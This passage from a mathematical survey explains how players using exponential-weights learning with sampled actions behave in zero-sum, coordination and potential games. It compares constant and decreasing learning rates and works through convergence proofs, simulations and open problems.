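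A stationary distribution can't put weight on the interior, because play spends a vanishing share of its time there. On each face of the boundary, the players are in effect playing a smaller zero-sum game, so the same reasoning rules out the interior of that face, then the interiors of its own faces, until only corners remain. In matching pennies, the smaller games are the four edges of the square. On each edge, one player plays a single action with certainty, and the other's log-ratio changes steadily, moving play towards a corner.

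The Feller property links the long-run averages of play to these stationary distributions, so in a round picked at random from the first $T$, both players are very likely to be close to pure strategies when $T$ is large. Bailey and colleagues summarize this as "agents will play pure strategies with probability 1 in the limit". This is true of a typical late round but not of a whole path, because in matching pennies both players switch between heads and tails infinitely often, and they have to pass through the even mix each time.

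The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each corner gets, since every mixture of corners is stationary. In matching pennies with equal learning rates and an even start, turning the square by 90 degrees leaves the process unchanged, so each corner gets a quarter of the time on average over runs. Each pair of actions also comes up a quarter of the time at equilibrium, so pair counts alone might suggest that the players were mixing evenly. In a long game, though, both players repeat their last action in almost every round.

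In a simulation by Bailey and colleagues, two players of matching pennies start at the equilibrium and play 3,000 rounds with $\eta=0.1$. They soon reach the boundary and then move along it, mostly clockwise, staying near each corner for a long time before moving quickly to the next. Moving from a probability of about 0.375 to 0.625 consistently takes six rounds. In games with ten actions per player, play also stays near pure profiles for long periods, but it doesn't rotate among them in a fixed order.

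The players' stays near pure strategies get longer, but the passages between them don't get slower. At $\eta=0.1$, a player's probability of heads takes at least 46 rounds to go from 0.99 to 0.01, however long the game has lasted. Far from the equilibrium, a switch by one player raises the summed divergence by about $\eta$ on average. This adds $2\eta$ to the log-ratio that the other player's next switch must undo, and one round undoes $2\eta$. Each stay is therefore about one round longer on average than the last, whatever the learning rate. By this estimate, a million rounds contain about 1,400 switches, and in roughly one round in fifteen some player has a probability of heads between 0.01 and 0.99.

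### Why long stays keep regret low

With a constant learning rate, the worst-case bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret in these games seems to grow much more slowly. A standard bound says that a player's regret is at most a constant plus

$$\sum_t \sum_a \big(p^{t+1}(a)-p^t(a)\big)\,u^t(a),$$

which is what the player would have gained by using each strategy one round earlier. A round in which the strategy hardly changes adds almost nothing.

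In matching pennies, this sum is twice the total distance the player's probability of heads moves. A complete switch from tails to heads therefore adds 2, and a stay near a corner adds almost nothing, however long it lasts. If the stays lengthen by about one round each time, there are about $\sqrt{2T}$ switches in $T$ rounds, and regret can't grow faster than $\sqrt T$. At $\eta=0.1$, there are about 200 switches in 20,000 rounds. Each player makes about half of them, and each switch adds 2, so the estimate is about 200. The worst-case bound is about 1,000.

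Bailey and Piliouras had used the same mechanism to prove that gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt T$ under exact feedback in two-player zero-sum games with two actions per player. They also calculated that in matching pennies, with $\eta=1$ and a particular starting point, regret after $n(n+1)/2$ rounds is $n/2$ plus a bounded amount, or about 70 after 10,000 rounds.

The evidence on exponential weights with sampled actions in larger games comes from simulations. Bailey and colleagues generated 30 random zero-sum games of each of three sizes and ran each game for 20,000 rounds. They then fitted a curve of the form $\beta t^\alpha$ to the first player's largest regret up to each round.

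| Actions per player | Fitted exponent α | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 87.7% to 99.0% |
| 20 | 0.38 to 0.61 | 93.7% to 98.8% |
| 40 | 0.45 to 0.73 | 94.3% to 99.3% |

All 90 exponents are well below 1, the exponent for regret that grows linearly with time. The good fits are weaker evidence than they look, because a running maximum never falls and a rising power curve fits most such sequences fairly well. The simulations also can't show whether the exponents would stay below 1 beyond 20,000 rounds. Nobody has proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for this process in general zero-sum games, but the simulations make such a bound plausible.

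### Random shocks instead of random draws

In the continuous-time model of Cauvin and colleagues, random shocks to the payoffs also drive players towards pure strategies. The shocks come from Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk, and the main assumption is that they do not vanish at any strategy profile or in any direction.

When players in a zero-sum game see only sampled actions, each player keeps returning close to some pure strategy, though not always the same one. The paper's bound on the expected time to come within $\varepsilon$ of a pure strategy is finite, but for exponential weights it grows exponentially in a quantity proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it is of little use for estimating the actual time.

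The theorem doesn't hold when players see only sampled actions, because the row player in the random-walk example of D'Andrea and colleagues always plays an even mix.

The two models agree on more for zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Cauvin and colleagues prove that the expected divergence goes to infinity, and that play leaves any closed interior region after a finite time on average but takes infinitely long on average to return. Their results hold for all "harmonic" games, a larger class in which the players' interests conflict in a similar way. But they stress that paths need not converge to the boundary with probability one, and compare them to Brownian motion. In their model, the shocks are as strong near a corner as anywhere else and can push play back into the interior. Sampling noise, by contrast, fades near a corner because the players almost always draw the same actions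 there, so play in matching pennies can leave every interior region for good.

*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies discrete-time learning with a constant learning rate in "null-monotone" games, which include two-player zero-sum games. It proves that the expected divergence from equilibrium goes to infinity, though not necessarily in every run. The theorem doesn't apply to exponential weights with sampled actions, because it requires a learning rule whose response to payoffs never flattens out, and exponential weights barely responds near a corner. It also assumes noise that can take a continuous range of values, while a round of sampled play has only finitely many outcomes.

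The same paper shows that in "strongly monotone" games, where a restoring force pulls play back toward the equilibrium, play is near it most of the time if the noise and the learning rate are small. No finite game played with mixed strategies is strongly monotone, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own strategy.

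## In which games is convergence certain when actions are sampled?

In matching pennies, sampled play never converges, and in some other games it converges in only some of the runs. D'Andrea and colleagues found that it converges with probability one in strong coordination games. In these games, two or more players have the same list of actions, numbered 1 to $m$. If everybody chooses action $k$, player $i$ earns a positive payoff that may depend on $i$ and $k$. Otherwise, everybody earns 0.

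The strict equilibria are the $m$ profiles in which all players choose the same action. By the theorem, players who start from any interior point almost surely end up repeating one of these profiles in every round. This holds for any constant learning rates, which may differ between players.

Convergence is certain in strong coordination games even if the players rank the equilibria differently, as when two friends each earn something only if they go to the same event, but one prefers concerts and the other football. The payoffs for disagreement needn't be zero either. Exponential weights depends only on the payoff differences between a player's own actions, so adding an amount to that player's payoffs that depends only on the others' actions doesn't affect play. After such an adjustment, and perhaps a renaming of one player's actions, every two-player game with two actions each and two strict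 equilibria is a strong coordination game. In Chicken, therefore, one player ends up always daring and the other always swerving.

Convergence is also certain when two drivers choose between two roads and react to each other's actual choices. They end up on separate roads with probability one, even at $\eta=40$. Under exact feedback with a large constant rate, by contrast, Palaiopanos and colleagues found cycles and chaos when the drivers start out identical.

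This result completes the classification of two-player games with two actions each and no ties. If a player has an action that is better whatever the opponent does, that player stops using the other action after finitely many rounds, and the opponent then settles on the best reply. If the game has two strict equilibria, play converges by the theorem. In the remaining games, about one in eight, best replies cycle and play never converges.

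With more players, a strong coordination game can also have pure equilibria that aren't strict. If two of four players choose action 1 and the other two choose action 2, all earn 0 and nobody can change that by switching alone. The theorem rules out convergence to such a profile.

### Why three actions are harder than two

For the coordination game with actions A and B, the earlier results almost prove that convergence is certain. Suppose that play converges to neither (A, A) nor (B, B). By the zero-one theorem, the probabilities of both profiles then go to zero, so play approaches the two remaining corners, (A, B) and (B, A). A single update can't move play from near one of these corners to near the other, so play would have to converge to one of them. This is impossible because limits must be Nash equilibria, and neither corner is one.

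With three actions, the argument breaks down. Take the two-player game in which both players earn 1 if they match:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the probabilities of all three matches go to zero, play approaches the profiles in which the players have no action in common. In these profiles, one player uses a single action and the other uses one or both of the remaining two. The profiles form a closed loop of six line segments through the corners (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2), in that order.

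No point on the loop is a Nash equilibrium, so play can't converge to any of them. But the zero-one theorem and the theorem about limits don't rule out that play drifts around the loop forever, getting ever closer to it. This seems unlikely, because a player who keeps seeing the opponent choose action 1 becomes more likely to choose it too. However, close to the loop the probability of action 1 may be $10^{-50}$, which takes a long time to recover from, and the opponent may switch to another action in the meantime.

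### The proof

D'Andrea and colleagues follow a single number, the inverse of the largest probability that all players choose the same action:

$$Z_t=\min_k\frac{1}{\prod_i p_i^t(k)}.$$

In the three-action game, $Z$ is 9 when both players mix evenly and 1 when both are certain to choose the same action. It tends to infinity exactly when the probabilities of all the strict equilibria go to zero. By the zero-one theorem, it is therefore enough to show that $Z$ tends to infinity with probability zero.

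The crucial step is that $Z$ is a supermartingale whenever it is large. D'Andrea and colleagues write this out for three or more players. With two players, payoffs of 1 and a common rate $\eta$, the calculation is shorter. Let $x_k$ and $y_k$ be the probabilities that the row and column players give to action $k$, and suppose that action 1 is currently the likeliest match, so that $Z=1/(x_1y_1)$. If the column player draws 1, the update multiplies $1/x_1$ by $1-(1-e^{-\eta})(1-x_1)$, which is below 1. If the column player draws another action $k$, the factor is $1+(e^\eta-1)x_k$, which is above 1. The average over the column player's draws is

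$$1-(1-e^{-\eta})\,y_1(1-x_1)+(e^{\eta}-1)\sum_{k\neq1}x_ky_k.$$

The average factor for $1/y_1$ is the same with $x$ and $y$ swapped. Since the players draw their actions independently, the average factor for $1/(x_1y_1)$ is the product of the two averages.

The last sum is the harmful part. Each $x_ky_k$ is at most $1/Z$, because action 1 is the likeliest match, so the harm is at most of order $1/Z$. The helpful parts are proportional to $x_1$ and $y_1$. The product of these two numbers is $1/Z$, so their sum is at least $2/\sqrt Z$. When $Z$ is large, $1/\sqrt Z$ is much bigger than $1/Z$, and the help outweighs the harm. Working out the constants, the expected factor is at most 1 whenever

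$$\sqrt{Z}\;\ge\;1+(m-1)e^{\eta}.$$

With three actions and $\eta=0.1$, this means $Z\ge10.3$, or that every match has a probability below 9.7%. If a different action has become the most likely match after the update, $Z$ is even lower, because it is a minimum.

For example, the players are near the loop when the row player uses the three actions with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the column player uses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495. The most likely match is on action 1, with probability 0.0098, so $Z\approx102$. At $\eta=0.1$, the row player's probability of action 1 hardly changes. The column player sees action 1 in 98% of rounds, and each time becomes about 10% more likely to choose it. The expected value of $Z$ after one round is at most 93.

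With $n$ players, a player learns something about action 1 only if all $n-1$ others draw it at the same time. The helpful part is then of order $Z^{-(n-1)/n}$. This is still larger than $1/Z$, but by a smaller margin, so $Z$ has to be larger before it becomes a supermartingale.

The rest of the argument is standard. A non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. If $Z$ tended to infinity, it would stay above the threshold from some round on, and from that round it would behave as a non-negative supermartingale. So for any given starting round, the probability that $Z$ stays above the threshold from then on and tends to infinity is zero. There are only countably many possible starting rounds, so the probability that $Z$ tends to infinity at all is also zero.

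### One extra payoff

The proof depends on the many zeros in the payoff table. D'Andrea and colleagues show this by changing one of them to 1/2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The strict equilibria are still the three matches. When the row player chooses 3 and the column player 2, both now earn 1/2, and either could earn 1 by switching alone. Yet for every threshold, there are profiles with $Z$ above it from which $Z$ rises on average.

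One such profile makes the pair (3, 2) very likely. Suppose both players choose action 1 with probability 0.01. The row player chooses 2 with probability one in a million and otherwise 3, and the column player chooses 3 with probability one in a million and otherwise 2. The most likely match is on action 1, with probability 0.0001, so $Z=10{,}000$. In about 98% of rounds the players draw (3, 2). Against these draws, action 1 earns nothing and the usual action earns 1/2, so both players become less likely to choose action 1. At $\eta=0.1$, the expected value of $Z$ after one round is about 11,010. In the original game only matches did harm, and a large $Z$ makes matches rare, but here (3, 2) also does harm and can be likely even when $Z$ is large.

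The remedy is a new function that counts the extra cell:

$$Z'=\min\left\{\frac1{x_1y_1},\;\frac1{y_2(x_2+x_3)},\;\frac1{x_3(y_2+y_3)}\right\}.$$

The second term is the inverse of the probability that the column player chooses 2 and the row player chooses 2 or 3. The third is the inverse of the probability that the row player chooses 3 and the column player chooses 2 or 3. In the example above, $Z'$ is about 1.02, so the profile is no longer a problem. D'Andrea and colleagues prove that $Z'$ is a supermartingale once it is large, so it can't tend to infinity either.

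This doesn't finish the proof, since $Z'$ can stay small while the players repeatedly draw (3, 2) and all three matches become rare. But each time they draw (3, 2), action 1 becomes less likely for both players, the row player's action 2 gains on action 3, and the column player's action 3 gains on action 2. From any profile where (3, 2) has a substantial probability, there is a probability bounded away from zero that the players keep drawing it until one of these two actions also has a substantial probability. A match is then fairly likely. If play returned infinitely often to profiles where (3, 2) has a substantial probability, the probability of a match would repeatedly rise back up, so it couldn't go to zero.

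So convergence still holds after the change, but the proof needed a function built specifically for this table. There is no known method for finding such a function from the payoffs.

### Which equilibrium play reaches

The theorem doesn't say which of the strict equilibria wins. In the coordination game with two actions, the probability $f(x,y)$ of ending at both-A is the average of its values at the four possible next states. With $x^+$ for the row player's probability of A after the opponent draws A, $x^-$ after a B, and likewise $y^+$ and $y^-$, the equation is

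$$\begin{aligned}f(x,y)={}&xy\,f(x^+,y^+)+x(1-y)\,f(x^-,y^+)\\&+(1-x)y\,f(x^+,y^-)+(1-x)(1-y)\,f(x^-,y^-).\end{aligned}$$

By the convergence theorem, this equation determines $f$, given the values at the corners and continuity away from (A, B) and (B, A). The difference between two solutions would satisfy the same equation, so its expected value would stay constant during play. Play almost surely converges to both-A or both-B, where the difference is zero, so the difference must be zero at every starting point. Nobody knows an explicit formula even for similar problems in one variable.

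If both players have the same learning rate, swapping the players leaves $f$ unchanged, and swapping the names of the actions turns $f$ into $1-f$. So the two equilibria are equally likely whenever $x+y=1$ in the interior. In the simulations of D'Andrea and colleagues, more than half of the runs ended at both-A wherever $x+y>1$, and fewer than half did wherever $x+y<1$.

They also observed that $f$ depends on more than the sum $x+y$. If the row player is certain to choose A, the column player converges to A from any positive starting probability, so $f(1,\,0.1)=1$. From (0.3, 0.8), which has the same sum, the simulated share is 75%.

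For small learning rates, the sum of the players' log-ratios is a much better guide to $f$. The random draws push this sum up or down, and early pushes matter most because any lead tends to grow. The total of these pushes, with later ones suitably discounted, has a variance of about $2\eta$. So $f$ is roughly the probability that a normal variable with mean equal to the initial sum of log-ratios and variance $2\eta$ is positive. At $\eta=0.1$, this gives 82% from (0.5, 0.6), 89% from (0.3, 0.8) and 96% from (0.2, 0.9), although the two probabilities add up to 1.1 in each case.

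The simulated shares don't fit this approximation well. At the stated learning rate of 0.1, it predicts 99.7% from (0.6, 0.7) and 89% from (0.3, 0.8), but the simulated shares are 93% and 75%. With 500 runs per start, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. A learning rate of about 0.33 would reproduce both simulated shares, so the runs may have used a larger rate than stated. The pattern across the grid doesn't depend on this discrepancy, but the individual entries are doubtful as values for $\eta=0.1$.

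### Congestion games with added noise

Kleinberg and colleagues' result on weakly stable equilibria covers a far larger class, all congestion games, but it needs added noise and small learning rates. Their proof approximates play by the solutions of a differential equation, and this approximation is accurate only when each step is small.

The conclusion is also weaker. As D'Andrea and colleagues summarize it, the players are at an approximate equilibrium most of the time. In a strong coordination game, the players eventually repeat one exact equilibrium forever. The difference hardly matters to someone who cares about average travel times on a road network, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the strategies ever stop changing.

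The result is useful because weakly stable equilibria are almost surely pure when the costs are random. In load-balancing games, where players choose machines and each player's cost depends on the load on their own machine, some mixed equilibria are worse than the best assignment by a ratio that grows without limit with the size of the game. Some correlated equilibria are exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium. A regret bound alone can't exclude such outcomes, but this learning process avoids them. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow players to have different learning rates, so each can choose between faster convergence and lower long-run regret.

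### What nobody has proved

In games with common payoffs, all players always earn the same amount. D'Andrea and colleagues checked that play always converges in these games when there are two players with two actions each, but they don't know whether this holds with more actions or more players. The result doesn't cover even a game with two rows and three columns, such as the one with payoffs 3, 0 and 2 in which the column player can choose a safe action.

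The obvious candidates to replace $Z$ are the common expected payoff and the probability of playing a strict equilibrium. In the coordination game these are the same function, and it can fall on average. A function like $Z'$ has to be constructed separately for each payoff table, and there are infinitely many tables. No counterexample is known either.

The other gap is the settling time, the round from which the players repeat one equilibrium for good. D'Andrea and colleagues ask for a bound on it and whether its expected value is finite. For strong coordination games, the calculation for $Z$ appears to show that the expected value is finite. Above some higher threshold, $Z$ falls by at least 1 per round on average, so the expected number of rounds until it is back below this threshold is at most its current value. Once it is below, the players have at least some fixed chance $d$ of repeating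 the most likely match forever. If they fail, they usually fail early, since deviations become exponentially rarer, and the failure raises $Z$ by at most a fixed factor. Each attempt therefore takes a bounded number of rounds on average, and the expected number of attempts is at most $1/d$, so the expected settling time is finite.

This is nearly useless as an estimate, because at $\eta=0.1$ the argument allows for tens of millions of attempts even in the two-action game. Players who start there should actually be close to one of the equilibria after about a hundred rounds, because most B's on the way to both-A set them back only temporarily. A useful bound would have to account for these setbacks, and nobody has one.

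## Why can proofs for decreasing learning rates not be reused?

With a constant learning rate, the convergence proof for strong coordination games uses a function built for their payoff tables, and convergence in general common-payoff games is still an open problem. If the learning rate shrinks over time, a single argument covers almost all common-payoff games and almost all other potential games. *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2017) uses this argument to show that players who react to sampled actions converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one in every generic potential game. (A game is generic if small changes to its payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria.) The learning rate in round $t$ is proportional to $1/t^\beta$, with $0<\beta\le 1$. The proof works at $\beta=0.01$, where the rate after 10,000 rounds is still 91%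 of its initial value, but fails at $\beta=0$, where the rate is constant.

### How the argument works when the rate shrinks

Players now weight the payoffs of round $t$ by $\eta_t$, so a payoff difference of 1 in that round moves a log-ratio by $\eta_t$. Expanding the update rule in powers of $\eta_t$ gives

$$p^{t+1}(a)=p^t(a)+\eta_t\Big[p^t(a)\big(u(a)-\bar u\big)+\xi^t(a)\Big]+O(\eta_t^2).$$

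Here $u(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ against the other players' mixed strategies, $\bar u$ is the player's average payoff, and $\xi^t(a)$ is the noise from the randomly drawn actions, which is zero on average. The first term in the bracket is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. One round therefore moves play along a solution of that equation for a time $\eta_t$, up to this noise and a second-order error.

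We can treat round $t$ as lasting $\eta_t$ units of time. The rates must have an infinite sum, because otherwise the total time would be finite. With $\eta_t=1/t^2$, the sum is about 1.64, so no log-ratio in the coordination game could move further than that from its starting value.

The textbook version of the method also requires the squares of the rates to have a finite sum. Noise in different rounds is uncorrelated, so its total variance is at most a multiple of $\sum\eta_t^2$, and the total noise after round $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. In the random-walk game of D'Andrea and colleagues, the row player is always indifferent. With $\eta_t=1/t$, the column player's log-ratio changes by $\pm1/t$ in round $t$, with random signs. It converges with probability one, and its limit depends mostly on the early draws and typically lies within about 1.3 of the start. With a constant rate, the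 log-ratio is a random walk and never converges. Shrinking rates can thus make play converge to an equilibrium where both players mix and draws still favour one action over another, which is impossible with a constant rate.

Noise from sampled actions is bounded, so a weaker condition is enough. Around round $t$, one unit of clock time contains about $1/\eta_t$ rounds, each with noise of order $\eta_t$, and their total noise is of order $\sqrt{\eta_t}$. The probability that this total exceeds a fixed tolerance falls exponentially in $1/\eta_t$. For any $\beta>0$, the sum of these probabilities over all units of clock time is finite, so the noise exceeds the tolerance only finitely often. If players also observe their payoffs with errors, $\beta$ has to be larger when big errors are more frequent.

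Play then follows the replicator equation more and more closely. If the equation starts from the strategies in use at some round, the largest gap between its path and actual play over any fixed length of clock time goes to zero as that round gets later. In 1999, Michel Benaïm, building on work with Morris Hirsch, described how processes with this property can behave in the long run.

So far the argument works in any finite game. In matching pennies, though, all it shows is that play shadows a family of closed loops. In a potential game, the expected potential Φ rises along the equation at the rate

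$$\frac{d\Phi}{ds}=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_i,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of the expected payoffs of player $i$'s actions, weighted by that player's own probabilities. The sum is positive unless every player is indifferent among the actions they use. Away from such rest points, Φ therefore rises by at least some fixed amount per unit of clock time, and late in the game the shadowing error is too small to undo this. Benaïm's theory then implies that play approaches a connected set of rest points. A generic game has finitely many, so play converges to one of them.

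Every pure profile is a rest point, including (A, B) in the coordination game, so the proof still has to exclude limits that aren't equilibria. The argument is much the same as in the limit theorem for constant rates. If the limit is pure and $\beta<1$, the probability of any other action falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct^{1-\beta}}$ for some $c>0$.

### Bandit feedback with shrinking rates

Under bandit feedback, the variance of the payoff estimates grows without limit as the probability of the action taken goes to zero, so the argument that controls the noise fails. Cohen and colleagues therefore mix in uniform play with total weight $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the estimates are bounded, and for any $\beta \in (0, 1]$ play converges with probability one to an approximate equilibrium, whose error vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

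To reach an exact equilibrium, the uniform play has to fade out, but slowly. The theorem for this case requires $\beta$ to be above 1/2 and at most 1, and

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\varepsilon_t^2}\to0,\qquad \sum_t\frac{\eta_t^2}{\varepsilon_t}<\infty,\qquad \frac{\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t+1}}{\eta_t^2}\to0.$$

No schedule meets all of these conditions as printed. The last condition makes $\varepsilon_t$ small compared with the sum of all later $\eta_k^2$, so the series in the middle diverges. Dividing by $\eta_t$ instead of $\eta_t^2$ in the last condition, which seems to be what the shadowing argument needs, would remove the conflict and allow, for example, $\eta_t=t^{-0.8}$ and $\varepsilon_t=t^{-0.3}$.

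### What goes wrong at a constant rate

With a constant rate, the noise per unit of clock time stays of order $\sqrt\eta$. Near the even mix of the coordination game at $\eta=0.1$, it moves a log-ratio by about 0.32. With $\eta_t=1/\sqrt t$, it also moves the log-ratio by about 0.32 at round 100, but by only 0.1 at round 10,000 and 0.01 at round 100 million. At a constant rate, every stretch of play in the interior has the same chance of departing from the equation by a given amount, so play that stays there long enough eventually departs by that amount.

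A similar thing happens in strongly monotone games, where a restoring force pulls play towards a single equilibrium. Lotidis and colleagues show that under a constant rate and persistent noise, play spends at least a fraction $1-r_0^2/r^2$ of its time within distance $r$ of an interior equilibrium, where $r_0$ is proportional to $\sqrt\eta$. Halving the radius of the region where play concentrates therefore requires cutting the rate to a quarter. Decreasing rates would shrink this region to a point, but play would approach the equilibrium very slowly.

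In the coordination game, sampling causes a second-order error that pulls the average probabilities towards 1/2 by an amount of order $\eta^2$ per round, or order $\eta$ per unit of time if each round counts as $\eta$ units. If the learning rate decreases to zero, this error vanishes in the limit and the average motion follows the replicator equation. At a constant rate, the error remains as a correction to the replicator equation, and the potential need not increase along the corrected path.

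One could try to do without the equation and show directly that the expected payoff rises on average in every round. This would make it a submartingale, and a bounded submartingale converges with probability one. But as already mentioned, D'Andrea and colleagues found that the expected payoff can fall on average even in the coordination game. A short calculation shows why. Let $x$ and $y$ be the row and column players' probabilities of A, and let $b=e^{\eta_2}-1$, where $\eta_2$ is the column player's rate. Averaging over the row player's draw, the expected change in $y$ is

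$$\mathbb E[\Delta y]=\frac{b\,y(1-y)\,\big[(2x-1)+b(x-y)\big]}{(1+by)\,(1+b(1-y))}.$$

Suppose the row player learns so slowly that $x$ hardly moves. The common payoff $xy+(1-x)(1-y)$ then changes by $2x-1$ times the change in $y$. So, apart from positive factors, its expected change has the sign of

$$(2x-1)^2+b\,(2x-1)(x-y).$$

The squared term is the benefit of learning, since the column player moves towards the action that the row player favours. The other term comes from the curvature and can have either sign. When the row player only slightly favours one action, $2x-1$ is close to zero and the squared term is much smaller than the curvature term.

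Take $y=1/4$ and $x$ just below 1/2, so that $x-y\approx1/4$. The sum is then negative whenever $2x-1$ lies between $-b/4$ and 0, and it is lowest at the midpoint, where $x=1/2-b/16$. There the expected payoff falls on average by about

$$\frac b8\cdot\frac{3b}{16}\cdot\frac b8=\frac{3b^3}{1024}.$$

D'Andrea and colleagues print $3b^3/2048$, which appears to be off by a factor of two, but their argument depends only on the sign. At $\eta_2=0.1$, the formula gives the fall of three millionths mentioned earlier.

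The rates have to be extremely unequal for this to happen. The row player's own learning raises the expected payoff by about $\eta_1/16$ per round at this profile, because the column player clearly favours B. The total change is negative only if $\eta_1$ is below about $3b^3/64$, which is 0.00005 when $\eta_2=0.1$. If both players use the same small rate, the formula gives a positive average change at every interior profile except the even mix, where the change is zero. So in this game, a proof for equal and small rates could still use the expected payoff, but a proof that lets each player choose any constant rate can't. For any fixed profile at which neither probability is 0, 1/2 or 1, the payoff rises on average once both rates are small enough, but no single threshold works for all such profiles.

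The proof for shrinking rates avoids this difficulty because it needs the payoff to rise only late in the game, away from rest points, and over a whole unit of clock time rather than in every round.

### What a constant rate gains

A constant rate has an advantage once play reaches a strict equilibrium. Suppose both players of the coordination game start with even mixes and have played only A so far. The table shows the probability that a given player plays B in the next round.

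| Rounds of A so far | η = 0.1 | Rate 1/√t | Rate 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.0066 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0056 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.00056 |

Over the first ten rounds, each player is less likely to deviate under the shrinking rates, because they start at 1. After that, the probability that a player deviates in round $t$ falls geometrically under the constant rate, but only like $0.56/t$ under the rate $1/t$. The sum of $0.56/t$ over all rounds is infinite, so the probability that nobody ever deviates is zero. For two players, the probability of no deviation in the first $T$ rounds falls roughly like $T^{-1.1}$.

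Play can still converge to both-A under the rate $1/t$, since a late B by one player barely moves the other's log-ratio. But both players keep drawing B forever, and the number of B's grows like $\ln T$. If the rate is $c/t$ and a deviation lowers a player's payoff by $\Delta$, its probability falls like $t^{-c\Delta}$. The players can stop deviating only if these probabilities have a finite sum, which requires $c\Delta>1$ for every possible deviation. With $\beta<1$ the sum is always finite.

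The constant-rate proofs don't carry over to decreasing rates either. They rely on play having the same chance of settling permanently on a strict equilibrium each time it returns to a given profile. Under $\eta_t=1/\sqrt t$, the chance of playing both-A forever from the even mix is about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ at round 100, when the rate is 0.1, and about $10^{-72}$ at round 10,000, when it is 0.01. Because this chance falls over time, repeated returns no longer guarantee that play eventually settles.

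Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2016), in *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging*, proved the general version of this trade-off for players who react to exact mixed strategies. From a start near a strict equilibrium, the distance to it is at most a constant times

$$\exp\Big(-a\sum_{k\le t}\eta_k\Big),$$

where $a$ depends only on the game and can be the smallest loss that any player suffers by deviating. Larger rates therefore give faster convergence, and a constant rate makes the distance shrink geometrically. For players with noisy information, they required the squares of the rates to have a finite sum and concluded that constant rates were no longer admissible. Later work on constant rates has overturned that conclusion.

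### Stability of strict equilibria with and without shrinking rates

Giannou and colleagues' theorem that strict equilibria attract nearby play uses a similar condition, $\sum\eta_t^2M_t^2<\infty$, where $M_t$ bounds the typical size of the payoff estimates. For sampled actions, $M_t$ is constant, so $\beta$ must be above 1/2. For bandit feedback with uniform play of weight $\varepsilon_t$, both $\sum\eta_t\varepsilon_t$ and $\sum\eta_t^2/\varepsilon_t$ must be finite. This holds when $\eta_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ shrink like $t^{-p}$ and $t^{-q}$, with $p$ just above 2/3 and $q$ just above 1/3.

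The proof for decreasing rates bounds a divergence between the equilibrium and current play by its starting value plus the accumulated drift, noise and second-order errors. Doob's maximal inequality, a standard bound on how far a fair random process ever strays, limits the noise in all rounds at once. The proof bounds each second-order error by its worst case, which is of order $\eta_t^2M_t^2$. At a constant rate, these bounds add up to infinity.

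For exponential weights with sampled actions, that worst case is far too pessimistic. The true second-order error in a round is about $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the player's payoffs across their own actions, weighted by the actions' probabilities. Near a strict equilibrium, almost all probability is on one action, so this variance is almost zero. Both the variance and the drift towards the equilibrium shrink in proportion to the probability of deviating. The noise dies out even if the learning rate does not decrease, because the players almost always draw the same actions. This is why the infinite product in the analysis of D'Andrea and colleagues gives local stability at every constant rate, however large.

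The theorem of Giannou and colleagues covers more learning rules and also errors in the payoffs, which don't fade near an equilibrium. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) handles such errors with a constant learning rate. In a continuous game, each player picks a point from a continuous range, such as a price. A finite game fits this model if the points are mixed strategies. An equilibrium is "robust" if it remains an equilibrium after every small change in the slopes of the players' payoffs. This means that moving away from it in any possible direction lowers the payoff of the player who moves by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance. Strict equilibria of finite games have this property.

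They prove that if the constant rate is small enough and play starts close enough to a robust equilibrium, play converges to it with probability as near to 1 as desired, even though the noise in the observations never fades. Suppose the equilibrium action is better than the alternative by 1 on average, and each observation of this advantage has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The log-ratio of the two actions' probabilities is then a random walk that rises by $\eta$ per round on average. After $t$ rounds, the total drift is $\eta t$, while the noise is only about $\eta\sqrt t$. The chance that the walk ever falls 2 below its starting point is at most $e^{-4/\eta}$, which is about $10^{-17}$ at $\eta=0.1$. Near the equilibrium, both drift and noise shrink when measured in probabilities, but the drift in the log-ratio stays constant, so its total outgrows the noise.

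For exponential weights, the distance to the equilibrium again shrinks geometrically. With Euclidean regularization, which underlies gradient descent, the distance reaches zero in finitely many rounds. Play cannot converge to an interior equilibrium if independent noise with a fixed distribution acts in every direction, which matches the effect of sampling in finite games.

Whether play converges to a boundary equilibrium that isn't robust can depend on the learning rule as well as the game. Lotidis and colleagues give an example with one player, who picks $x$ between 0 and 1 and receives $-\tfrac34x^{4/3}$. The best choice is $x=0$, but the slope of the payoff, $-x^{1/3}$, vanishes there. Under entropic regularization, which exponential weights uses, $x$ shrinks exponentially as the player's cumulative score falls. The slope then also becomes exponentially small, so the score behaves like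 a symmetric random walk and the player converges to $x=0$ with probability zero. With the regularizer $-2\sqrt x$, $x$ shrinks only like one over the square of the score. The slope then shrinks slowly enough that it drives the score to $-\infty$, and the player converges to $x=0$ with probability one.

### Bandit feedback at a constant rate

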